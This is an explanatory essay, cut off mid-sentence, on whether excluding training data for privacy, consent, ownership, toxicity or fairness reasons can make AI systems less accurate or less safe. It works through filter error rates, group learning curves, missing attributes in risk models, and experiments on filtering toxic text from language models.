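# Can excluding training data for ethical reasons make AI systems less safe?

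## What is left out of training data, and what "less safe" means

Developers train AI systems on very large collections of text, images or records, and they discard much of what they collect. Some of it is poor material, such as duplicates and broken pages. They leave out other data for ethical reasons: the people concerned did not consent, somebody else owns the work, the content is offensive or dangerous, or a recorded trait such as race could help someone discriminate. This is ethical exclusion, and its purpose is usually to protect people. But a system learns only from what remains, and the discarded material may have held something that safety depends on, such as enough photographs of a minority group to tell its members apart, or enough abusive messages to recognise new ones.

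### How a filter changes what a model learns

An AI model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs examples through the model, measures the errors in the output and changes the weights to reduce them, without anyone writing the rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides this work into stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Post-training then shapes its behaviour. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, reward the outputs they want and penalise the rest, which is how a chatbot learns to refuse certain requests.

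Excluding data from pretraining aims to prevent a model from acquiring certain knowledge, whereas a refusal leaves that knowledge in place. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites evidence that the choice of pretraining data greatly affects both what a system can do and what it tends to do. AI systems also still perform worse in languages that are rare in their training sets, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

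Developers can't read billions of documents, so they use filters to decide which ones to remove from the training set. A filter can be a word list or a classifier, which is a model that gives each document a score. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used both to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a language model. A list of suspicious terms picked out candidate documents, and a classifier scored each one for the probability of unsafe content. The filter removed documents that scored above a threshold. Because the classifier processed only the documents the word list had caught, it used less than 1% of the computation that training took.

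Filters remove some harmless documents and keep some harmful ones. Suppose a million documents include 10,000 harmful ones, and a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 3% of the rest. It removes 9,500 harmful documents and 29,700 harmless ones, and leaves 500 harmful ones in. About three quarters of what it removes is harmless, even though the classifier is fairly good, because harmless documents far outnumber harmful ones. A lower threshold would catch more of the remaining 500 but also remove more harmless documents. Both errors affect the model. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining, points out that a missed document remains available for ordinary training, and that wrongly flagging a document removes potentially useful content.

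Real filters work much like the invented one. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data of an image generator it released in 2022. OpenAI deliberately set a low threshold because it reasoned that teaching a model more later is much easier than making it forget. The filters discarded about 5% of the data set, and most of those images broke no rule. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier that scores documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). It treated everything scored 3 or above as harmful, which came to 5.5% of the training text.

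*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that mistakes in a classifier's labels make filtering much worse, but that even a bad classifier can filter well if engineers set its threshold to catch nearly everything and train a larger model. This also removes more harmless material. The loss would matter little if that material were a random sample of all the harmless data, but it often has a pattern, which is what causes problems for safety.

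### Grounds for exclusion

Privacy and consent are the most familiar ethical reasons for excluding training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters used to remove or redact personal details that were not needed for training from the pretraining data of Beam, a model from November 2026.

Ownership is a separate matter, since a photographer may object to the use of a picture in which nobody appears. Owners often object through an opt-out, a signal or request that data not be used. The oldest such signal on the web is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the parts that automated programs should not visit. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Common Crawl, the nonprofit web archive from which many training sets derive, follows these files. Other crawlers do not always comply. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative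 AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which some ignored the file, seldom checked it, or posed as other programs that had wider access.

Developers remove offensive content partly for the sake of the people it demeans and partly to stop a model from reproducing it. OpenAI filtered graphic sexual and violent images, and images of some hate symbols, out of the training data for DALL·E 3 (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). Developers also remove knowledge that is dangerous but not necessarily offensive. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers removed technical biology documents because of what a malicious reader might do with the contents.

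The last ground concerns sensitive attributes, which are recorded traits such as race, sex, age or health that law or ethics restricts using. European data protection law in principle forbids processing several of these, including racial origin and health. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, applied that rule to AI training in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The draft requires a specific legal exception before anyone scrapes such data, and recommends filters that keep whole categories of data from being collected.

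Exclusion can remove a whole record or only one attribute of every record. A hospital that deletes the race column from its files still has every patient, while one that drops everyone who declined to share their data has fewer patients, and possibly a different mix of them. DataComp CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web, used both methods. Its creators discarded an image and its caption if a detector flagged either as sexual or toxic, but they only blurred faces and kept the rest of the picture. Removing an attribute does not guarantee that a model can't infer it. Models trained on the blurred images performed about as well on the creators' benchmarks as models trained on unblurred ones, yet Hong and colleagues report that they could still classify people's race and gender far better than chance. The creators suspected that clothing, setting and other surroundings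 gave the information away, or that the blurring had missed some faces.

### The moral case for exclusion

CommonPool also supplies some of the strongest evidence for leaving data out. Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of it, 12.8 million samples, searched the captions and the text inside the images with automated tools, and checked the results by hand. They found credit cards, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with a caption that gave the child's full name and condition. A keyword search for résumés found 3,634 images that could still be downloaded. Of these, 805 showed legible documents that were not obviously fake, and the team matched 168 to real people through LinkedIn profiles or news articles. Some résumés disclosed disability, race, criminal record or the birth dates of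 the applicant's children. The sample implies that the full collection contains between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés that could be matched to real people in this way. The team also estimated that the blurring tool had missed at least 100 million real faces.

The résumé count is a minimum, since the search covered only some English keywords and excluded anyone the team could not trace online. Hong and colleagues grant that some of the job seekers clearly wanted strangers to read about their careers, but argue that this does not settle the privacy question. They say privacy depends on whether information is passed on in ways that fit the setting where a person shared it, an idea the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity. A man who posts his résumé to find work has offered it to employers, not to the builders of an image model, and if he posted it before such models existed,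 he could not have considered that use. Scattered documents are also obscure because finding them takes effort, and a scraper removes that obscurity by gathering them into one file.

An opt-out is a weak remedy on this view, because people must find out that they are in a data set nobody told them about and then track down every copy. The DataComp sets had been downloaded 2.2 million times. The audit therefore favors acting on the data set before dealing with the models trained on it.

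Artists and other rights holders make a related argument about bargaining power. Hutiri and colleagues write that consent is a precondition for being paid, and that artists cannot withdraw a work once it has gone into a model. They add that a choice made at training time covers every later use of the model, including uses the artist would find repugnant, so they want further consent checks when a user prompts the model. They also acknowledge that when creators block scrapers, developers lose varied, high-quality material.

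People who want dangerous knowledge kept out of training data aim to protect the public from harm. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Skladany (2025) proposes banning research in behavioural economics and neuroscience from training sets, because a system that knows how framing or loss aversion sways people could use that knowledge on consumers and voters. He argues that it is nearly impossible for output controls to stop every bad answer, and that a model without this knowledge would produce fewer of them. But such a model may also be poor at helping people recognise when these techniques are being used on them.

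The arguments from consent and ownership do not depend on how well the resulting system works. Using a patient's medical photograph can wrong her even if it improves the model's diagnoses. If excluding such data increases errors, that is a drawback to weigh against her claim, but it does not show that the claim is mistaken. The case for privacy is also partly about safety, because attackers have extracted memorised personal details from trained models. Removing personal information does not always help as much as one would expect. Hong and colleagues cite research in which removing some of it could lead a model to memorise details that remained.

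### Four senses of "less safe"

A system can be unsafe because it gives wrong results that hurt people, as when a diagnostic model misses a tumour or a face recognition system sends the police to the wrong address. Face recognition software converts each photograph into a list of numbers, scores how alike two lists are, and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. A false match treats two different people as the same person, which can put an innocent person under suspicion or let someone unlock a stranger's phone. A false non-match fails to link two photographs of the same person, which may strand a traveller at a passport gate or let someone with two identities pass. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so a single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistake a system makes or who is harmed by it.

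A second danger is harmful output, such as insults, unsolicited sexual images, or a private address repeated to a stranger. A third is failure to recognise harm, as when a moderation tool passes a threat written in slang. The fourth is usefulness to wrongdoers, where the system does what a malicious user wants. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

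One exclusion can push these in opposite directions. To check its filters for DALL·E 2, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image generator with identical settings, one on filtered images and one on the full set. The filtered model produced fewer explicit and violent images, but when asked for "a ceo" it produced almost only men, whereas the unfiltered model had favoured men less strongly. OpenAI counted words in the captions and found that the filters had cut mentions of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. It suspected that images of women on the web are more often sexualised and that its classifiers might also be biased. Drawing too few female chief executives is a fairly mild error, but losing one group's images in the same way could do more harm in a system that identifies people or examines their skin.

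OpenAI could see the side effect only because it had trained both versions. A fair judgement of any exclusion requires three versions of the same system: one trained with the data, one without them, and one with a replacement. The replacement might be artificial data, which the EDPB suggests, or material from willing contributors, such as the voice recordings volunteers give to Mozilla's Common Voice project. Minder and colleagues built all three versions for language models. One model learned from every document, and one learned nothing from the documents scored as harmful. For others, the researchers kept those documents but added short written reflections on what was wrong or valuable in them. To keep the first two models comparable, they left the harmful documents in the filtered model's training stream but switched off learning on them, so the order and grouping of everything else stayed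 the same.

A test without the third version can easily overstate the harm an exclusion does. OpenAI later gave extra weight in training to the kinds of images that its filters had made less common. This reduced the gap between "woman" and "man" to about two percentage points without restoring any of the excluded images.

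## Why missing data can raise errors for some people more than others

OpenAI's filters removed more pictures of women than of men from the training set. Uneven removal like this causes extra mistakes only if the model could still have learned something from the missing examples. Researchers study this with learning curves, which show how a model's error falls as the number of training examples grows.

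### A learning curve for each group

Error tends to fall quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A short formula fits this pattern for many kinds of model:

error = c + a·n^(−b)

Here n is the number of training examples from a group. The floor, c, is the error that would remain with unlimited examples, either because the records contain too little information or because the model is too simple. More examples can reduce the other term, a·n^(−b). Its size depends on a, and b controls how fast it shrinks. With b = 0.5, a developer needs four times as many examples to halve the term. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) fitted such a curve to each group separately in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*

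Suppose a system serves two groups, with c = 0.02, a = 1 and b = 0.5 for both. Its developers have 90,000 examples from one group and 2,500 from the other. The second term is then 1 divided by the square root of n, so the larger group's error is 0.02 + 1/300, or 2.33%, and the smaller group's is 0.02 + 1/50, or 4.00%. A filter then removes 6% of the larger group's examples and 42% of the smaller group's.

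| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Examples before filtering | 90,000 | 2,500 |
| Error before filtering | 2.33% | 4.00% |
| Examples after filtering | 84,600 | 1,450 |
| Error after filtering | 2.34% | 4.63% |

The filter removes 5,400 of the larger group's examples and only 1,050 of the smaller group's, yet the system makes about one extra error in every 10,000 decisions for the larger group and 63 for the smaller. Part of the difference comes from the uneven removal rates, which resemble those that auditors have measured for different dialects of English. But equal rates would also hurt the smaller group more, because it is on the steep part of the curve. If the filter had removed 42% of both groups' examples, the larger group's error would have risen by 0.10 percentage points and the smaller group's by 0.63. If the two groups use the system in proportion to their original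 numbers, the average error rises from 2.38% to 2.41%, so a developer who checked only the average would notice very little.

Real curves are often flatter than this one. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) fitted the same formula to large tabular datasets of the kind companies keep, and found values of b from about 0.006 for delivery times to 0.34 for bank fraud. If b were 0.2 and the smaller group still started at 4.00%, the filter would raise its error to 4.23% rather than 4.63%. The exponents are also uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) used a design with 127 replicators to estimate how far to trust an exponent from a single research group.

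### What a model learns from other groups

The worked example treats the groups as if developers trained a separate model for each, so that nothing learned from one group helps with the other. Most systems pool their data. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, therefore added a term for shared learning:

error = c + s·n^(−p) + t·N^(−q)

The middle term depends on n, the number of examples from the group itself, and the last term depends on N, the number from all groups together. s and t set the sizes of these terms, and p and q set how fast they shrink as n and N grow. If two groups follow the same rule except for a fixed difference, the model needs a group's own examples only to estimate that difference, and it can learn the rest from both groups' examples.

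If half of the reducible part of the error in the invented system is specific to each group and half is shared, s and t are both 0.5, with both exponents still 0.5. The smaller group's error then starts at 3.16%, and the filter raises it to 3.48%. Shared learning lowers the error and roughly halves the increase caused by the filter.

How much one group's data helps a model with another group varies a great deal. When Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to photographs of animals and vehicles, only a group's own pictures seemed to matter, and the exponents were close to 0.5. For book reviews, online-course records and incomes, the total number of examples mattered more. Pictures of older patients' skin lesions helped a model with patients under 55, but pictures from the younger patients helped little with the older ones. Chen and colleagues found in early tests that training a separate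 model for each group raised both groups' errors, because each model had fewer examples to learn from.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues also split each group's error into variance, bias and noise, which have different remedies. If the same kind of model were trained many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size, its predictions for one person would vary. Variance is the error that comes from this scatter around the typical prediction. Bias is the error that comes from the typical prediction differing from the best one possible with the recorded information, as when a model fits a straight line to a curved relationship. Noise is the error that remains even in that best prediction, because people with identical records can have different outcomes.

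A group's expected error is the sum of its noise, bias and variance, so the gap between two groups' errors is the sum of the differences in each. These differences can add up or cancel out. For yes-or-no predictions, variance is subtracted instead of added where the typical prediction is wrong, because varying the prediction sometimes produces the right answer by luck.

The learning curve falls as examples accumulate because variance shrinks, and it levels off at a floor set by noise and lasting bias. Removing people's records mainly increases variance, which a developer can repair by adding more records from the same group. Extra records can't repair the effect of removing an attribute, because that increases noise. Chen and colleagues proved that if two groups differ in noise, no model can give them equal errors on average unless it gets more information or predicts less well than it could.

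They tested the approach on census data, with a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The model missed different shares of high-earning men and women, and this gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, which suggests that variance caused part of it. But the fitted curves implied that a gap of about four percentage points would remain with unlimited data. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, possibly because the recorded facts explained men's salaries better. If so, more detail about managers' jobs might help more than data on more people.

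Group size does not reliably predict error. When the team predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients, Hispanic patients had the lowest error although they made up only 3.4% of the total, compared with 71% for white patients. The invented example used the same values of a, b and c for both groups, but real groups can have different values.

### How many examples each group should get

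Rolf and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed number of training examples among groups so that the average error across the whole population is as low as possible. Under their formula, with the same exponents for every group, a group's best share is proportional to

(g·s)^(1/(p+1))

where g is the group's share of the population and s is the size of the error that only its own examples can reduce. Because the power is less than 1, it pulls the shares closer together. If s is the same for all groups, a small group should get more than its share of the population, even when the developer cares only about the average.

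In the worked example, the smaller group supplies 2.7% of the examples. If that is also its share of the population, its share of the examples under the formula would be 8.4%, or about 7,770 examples instead of 2,500. Its error would fall from 4.00% to 3.13%, while the larger group's would rise from 2.33% to 2.34%. The filter also raises the larger group's error by 0.01 percentage points, but it leaves the smaller group worse off.

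Rolf and colleagues then trained models on different mixtures from five datasets. Overall error rose sharply on pictures of animals and vehicles when animals made up less than 10% of the training set, and on skin lesions when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20%. Overall error changed less on the other three datasets. Giving extra weight to a scarce group's examples, as OpenAI did to reduce the imbalance its filters had caused, sometimes helped when the group was very small. It helped less than starting with a well-balanced training set.

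The formula's results vary too much to rely on when choosing a data mixture. The team used 5,000 book reviews to estimate the best mixture for a new set of 40,000, and repeated this ten times with different starting samples. The recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%.

### What a missing attribute does

Deleting an attribute can make different people look the same. Consider two invented groups of patients who are alike on every recorded predictor. In one group 20% will develop a disease, and in the other 40% will. The low-risk group is three times as large. A model that can't see which group a patient belongs to can do no better than predict the average for everyone:

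0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40% = 25%

If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 30%, no patient qualifies under the model without the attribute. Of 1,000 patients, 250 are in the high-risk group, and the 100 of them who will fall ill go untreated. A model with the attribute would predict a risk above 30% for all 250.

Checking the overall predictions would not reveal the problem, because the model predicts a 25% risk and a quarter of the patients do fall ill. Collecting data on a million more patients would not help either if the records still lacked the fact that distinguishes the two groups. Which group is harmed depends on their relative sizes. If the high-risk group were three times as large as the low-risk group, the model would predict 35% for everyone, and doctors would treat the whole low-risk group unnecessarily.

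*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) uses similar numbers to show how someone could deliberately discriminate. A court detains defendants whose risk of reoffending is above 30%, and 20% of both Black and white defendants reoffend. A dishonest official gives Black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40% but gives every white defendant the average, 20%. The court then releases all the white defendants, including the dangerous ones, even though the scores are right on average for both groups. The paper compares this to redlining, in which lenders looked only at a neighbourhood's average income so they could refuse creditworthy minority applicants.

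A missing attribute can even make everyone worse off. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) constructs a lending example in which the same fact about an applicant means different things in two groups. Without knowing an applicant's group, the bank can't separate good borrowers from bad ones, so lending becomes too risky, which hurts both groups and the bank.

*Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, by the economist Manski (2021), gives the general rule that ignoring a predictive attribute can never improve decisions if risk estimates are accurate and the doctor wants only what is best for each patient. Ignoring it makes decisions worse only where knowing it would have changed the best decision. In the example above, the missing attribute would do no harm if the treatment cut-off were 15% or 50%, because with or without it, doctors would treat everyone at the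 first cut-off and no one at the second.

A large loss of accuracy can have a small practical effect. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) found that between 84% and 97% of people in each racial group got the same screening advice from models with and without race, and that the rest had little to gain or lose from different advice because they were close to the cut-off. They expect larger losses when a shortage forces doctors to ration care, because people who would clearly benefit from care are then close to the cut-off.

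Manski accepts that some patients fear the misuse of racial data, and asks those who want to exclude the data to show that the social benefit of doing so exceeds the harm to care. But his rule depends on accurate risk estimates, and many models learn from records that measure the wrong thing.

### When removal costs nothing or helps

Some data repeat what the rest already contain. In the robot-training experiments of *CUPID* (2025), about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance on one task, but on another, removing almost any demonstration made the robot perform worse. Attributes can also be redundant. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* reports that adding race to a model of violent reoffending in Broward County, Florida, did not improve it. Often the overlap is only partial. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine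 or methamphetamine*, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of white patients had a cardiovascular event, but dropping race would understate a typical Black patient's risk by only about 3 percentage points because the other predictors already reflected much of the difference.

Data from whole groups can be redundant in the same way, which seriously challenges the simple learning curve. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, trained models to read chest X-rays, examine skin lesions, recognise toxic comments and sort handwritten digits. They trained each model on a general sample, then trained it further on sets in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% while the total stayed constant. The X-ray model did equally well on old patients whether or not the second set included any. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if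 the second set had none of them. Neither a group's scarcity in the first sample nor the model's initial error on that group reliably predicted whether its accuracy would suffer.

The best predictor was how far apart the model placed the groups internally. These models turn each input into a list of numbers before making the final decision. If sick patients from two groups produce similar lists, and healthy patients do too, a rule learned on one group will work for the other. Alloula and colleagues proved a version of this for models in which only the final layer changes. For people with the same correct answer, let ε be the largest difference between the two groups in the chance that a person's list falls in any given region. Changing the mix of groups in the training data can alter a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. In the digit experiment, a model that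 separated odd from even numbers worked on digits in an unseen colour but failed on unseen digits.

The exclusions in these experiments were milder than most exclusions made for ethical reasons. The first sample usually included the groups that the second left out, and the researchers replaced the examples they removed with others. When they retrained the whole network or started from scratch, the pattern was the same, but the effects were up to ten times as steep.

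Removing data can also improve a model. Rolf and colleagues had 16,965 skin images from several studies. The largest study contributed 7,401, all of harmless lesions. When they left it out, the model's score on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905. The score is the chance that the model ranks a malignant lesion above a harmless one. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) analyses when this kind of gain is possible in an idealised classification problem. Keeping only the hard examples worked better than keeping everything when data were plentiful and the labels were good, but keeping everything was better when data were scarce or the labels were poor. Underrepresented groups are often short of data, so they are less likely to gain. And an ethical filter removes examples because of their content or lack of consent, not their difficulty,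 so any gain of this kind would be partly luck.

An informative attribute can make predictions worse if the labels are wrong. Courts want to predict crime, but their records show arrests. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each one was more likely to lead to an arrest. But a model trained on arrests will rate that person as riskier, because they are also more likely to be arrested again. Leaving out the neighbourhood can therefore improve predictions of crime.

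They say developers should leave an attribute out if, among people who are alike on the other predictors, its correlation with the recorded label has the opposite sign to its correlation with the true outcome. If the label differs from the truth only by random error, more information still helps. Developers can rarely observe the true outcome, so they have to make assumptions about it. Removing an attribute also doesn't reliably make models fairer. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested this in four public-policy settings and found that it made the models somewhat fairer in two, less fair in one and no different in the fourth.

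Developers can also replace the data they remove with substitutes from elsewhere. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, studied models trained on a few examples from the group of interest and many from other sources. In one test, they used male cancer patients' records to help predict outcomes for female patients. Substitutes reduce variance, but they add bias if they differ from the real data. If developers simply pool everything, bias dominates the error as they add more substitutes, and the model ends up no better than one trained on substitutes alone. With the right weight on each source, substitutes generally reduced the error even when they were quite unlike the real data. Developers can find that weight by testing on real examples kept out of training, so they still need some data from the group.

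Replacing an attribute with other information can also work. The developers of a calculator for urinary infections in young children replaced race with how long the fever had lasted and the child's history of infection. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) found in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* that this hardly changed the expected benefit of the resulting decisions.

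### Predictions to test

If the learning curve is a good guide, removing the same share of data from otherwise similar groups should raise errors most for the smallest groups, and much of that increase should not show up in average scores. Putting back examples from the affected group should reverse the increase. Adding the same number of examples from other groups should help less, unless the model can use what the groups have in common.

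The work on internal separation suggests instead that exclusion should do the most damage where the missing material looks unlike everything that remains. It should do little where the model already treats the missing and remaining material alike, even if the excluded group is tiny. The same should hold for kinds of content as well as kinds of people. A model trained without any threats in slang should be bad at recognising them if they look nothing like the threats or the slang it was trained on. The learning curve also leaves out how a network stores rare material, and a toy experiment suggests that rare features overlap more with other features inside the network.

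Adding more records should not remove errors caused by a missing attribute. These errors are likely to affect people for whom the attribute would have changed the decision, and to increase when rationing moves the cut-off. They are likely to decrease when other predictors carry the same information. Removing the attribute should improve predictions where it gives misleading information about the true outcome.

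## Experiments that remove offensive text from language models

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, so a model trained on insults can also produce them. The same training may help it recognise insults. Researchers measure these abilities separately. To measure toxic output, they give the model the start of a sentence and score how toxic its continuation is. To test toxicity detection, they give it messages written by people and count how often it labels them correctly.

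Most of the scores in this research come from the Perspective API, a classifier that the Google unit Jigsaw trained on human-rated online comments. It estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is toxic. A text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily nastier. Some researchers used the classifier both to filter the training text and to grade the resulting models. A model may then seem less toxic than it is, because it has learned to avoid the words that the classifier flags.

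### Early results on minority dialects

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned-up set of web pages from Common Crawl. They trained three more copies on versions of C4 that left out documents with toxicity scores above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Each model wrote 25 continuations of every test opening, and the team recorded how often at least one scored above 0.5 for toxicity. With toxic openings, this happened 87% of the time for the model trained on unfiltered data and 41% for the one trained on the most heavily filtered data. With harmless openings, the rate fell from 44% to 17%.

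Checking the output worked better than filtering the training data. In another test, the unfiltered model wrote up to four continuations, and a program returned the first one that a separate classifier rated as clean, or the cleanest of the four if none passed. The toxicity figures were 31% for toxic openings and 5% for harmless ones. Combining this check with the strictest training filter lowered them to 8% and 1%. Human raters agreed that the methods made the models less toxic, but they often disagreed with the classifier's high toxicity scores for text from heavily detoxified models.

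But the models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, especially text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured a similar loss in GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. They did not filter its pretraining data. The closest method they tested was to train GPT-2 further on comments that raters had judged harmless, so that it might forget the rest. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

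The extra training raised GPT-2's perplexity on harmless tweets in what the team calls White-Aligned English from 62 to 156, a factor of 2.5. On versions of the same tweets in African-American English, perplexity rose from 193 to 540, a factor of 2.8, and on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim" it rose from 129 to 425, a factor of 3.3. GPT-2 already predicted the dialect worse before detoxification, with three times the perplexity, and the extra training widened that gap only slightly in proportion, while it had a larger effect on tweets that mention minority identities. Some of the overall increase probably arose because the researchers trained on comments and tested on tweets.

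Other methods could do much more damage. One of them uses a second, smaller model to adjust GPT-2's word choices. At the method's highest setting, perplexity on African-American English was almost 400 times that on White-Aligned English. Crowdworkers who compared continuations of 100 tweets also rated the detoxified models lower on topic, fluency and style when the tweet was in African-American English.

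Xu and colleagues blame the labels in toxicity datasets. Raters who don't know the dialect mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse names the groups it targets. A classifier trained on these labels associates dialect and identity words with toxicity, so a filter built on it will remove harmless text by and about the same people. The filter could therefore produce the uneven removal rates that make errors rise fastest for small groups.

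### Filtering at five thresholds

The experiment that later researchers argue with most is in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023). The team trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters to study several choices about pretraining data, including its age, quality and toxicity. To study toxicity, they filtered C4 and the Pile, a collection drawn from 22 sources, at thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. They then fine-tuned every model in the same way, training it further on labelled examples of the task they wanted to test, so any consistent differences between the models should come from pretraining.

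These are the results for C4. Changes in toxic output and toxicity detection are percentages of the unfiltered model's scores, and changes in question answering are in points.

| Threshold | Share of documents kept | Toxic output | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2 |
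| 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7 |

The strictest filter halved toxic output and lowered the model's average detection score by about a twentieth, a trade-off that a chatbot developer might gladly accept. Most of the drop came from the two tests that used DynaHate, a collection of messages that its creators designed to fool classifiers. Scores on those tests fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6, while scores on the other two each fell by less than two points. Someone who wants to get abuse past a moderator will write messages like those in DynaHate. The result also fits the prediction that exclusion does most harm where new material looks unlike anything left in the training set.

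Small differences in the table are unreliable. Longpre and colleagues report two sets of detection scores for training on all of C4, one listed with the toxicity filter results and one with the quality filter results. The two sets differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test, and the drops at the four milder thresholds are no bigger than that. The drop at 0.3 is harder to dismiss, though it was smaller on the Pile. There, the same threshold kept 60% of the documents and reduced detection by 2.7% and toxic output by 31%.

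A more serious problem is that the filtered models learned from fewer documents. A model trained on 61% of a dataset might do worse whatever the other 39% contained, and the team concedes that this may explain the fall in question answering. Two of their other results suggest that dataset size is not the whole explanation. Removing low-quality text until 46% of C4 was left improved detection by 1.8% and question answering by 0.7 points. Reversing the toxicity filter, so that it removed the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores, improved detection on all four tests and question answering by 1.7 points, but it also increased toxic output by 16%.

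These comparisons show that a smaller dataset can produce a better model, but they don't prove that toxicity itself was useful, because toxic documents differ from others in many ways. In C4 they were about 2.5 times as long as the average document, and a quality classifier tended to rate them higher than the least toxic documents. Among the sources in the Pile, books had the most profanity and sexual content, but also some of the best writing. Leaving out books, which made up 7% of the training text, reduced toxic output by 6% and toxicity detection by 1.3%. Isolating the effect of toxicity would require replacing each toxic document with a harmless one of similar length, style and subject.

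The type of filter also mattered. A list of banned words removed 21% of C4 and reduced toxic output by 26%. The classifier, at a threshold of 0.7, reduced it by nearly as much while removing only 14%. Thresholds don't carry over from one dataset to another. Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6% of their documents scored 0.5 or more, but the same threshold removed 24% of documents in the later experiment. The later team used a version of C4 without the banned-word filter, which may explain much of the difference.

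### Developers' reasons for filtering

Companies have published little about why they chose particular filters. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 17 well-known language models and found that many developers didn't describe how they selected training data, and that those who did rarely explained why. Google filtered the data for its T5 model with a banned-word list and used classifiers for LaMDA, a model for conversation. DeepMind filtered the text for Gopher and Chinchilla with SafeSearch, Google Search's tool for hiding explicit results. For GPT-3, PaLM and the first LLaMA, the survey lists a quality filter but no toxicity filter.

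OpenAI's argument for heavy filtering, made for DALL·E 2, is that it is hard to make a model forget what it has learned. Others favour light filtering because developers can restrain a model's output after pretraining, while fine-tuning doesn't fully restore a weakened ability to recognise abuse. Longpre and colleagues therefore advise developers to protect toxicity detection during pretraining and deal with toxic output later. For models meant to work on toxic material, such as moderation tools, they recommend removing some of the least toxic text instead.

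This advice assumes that later safeguards work equally well whatever text the model was trained on. If they work better on a model trained on more abusive text, the argument for light filtering is much stronger.

### How rare material overlaps with other material

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out to show that training on toxic text can lead to better models. They start from evidence that post-training bypasses a model's ability to produce toxic text rather than erasing it. If the ability will survive anyway, they reason, developers might do better to make it stand out inside the network, so that a safeguard can find and suppress it.

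Their argument depends on how networks store information. The list of numbers that stands for a text inside a network can be pictured as a point in space. A feature, such as the presence of an insult, corresponds to a direction in that space. A network usually needs to represent more features than its space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and some features must partly overlap. The team measures this with a quantity it calls entanglement:

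entanglement of feature i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

Here vᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of feature i. The product vᵢ · vⱼ is 0 when the two arrows are at right angles, 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose the direction for toxicity had a product of 0.8 with the direction for medical vocabulary. Moving the model 10 units away from toxicity would then also move it 8 units away from medical vocabulary, and its answers about medicine might get worse.

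To see how the amount of data affects entanglement, Li and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial sequences. Three random processes generated the data, each producing four distinct sequences, so there were 12 features for a network with only four dimensions. With M dimensions and N features, the largest overlap can't be lower than

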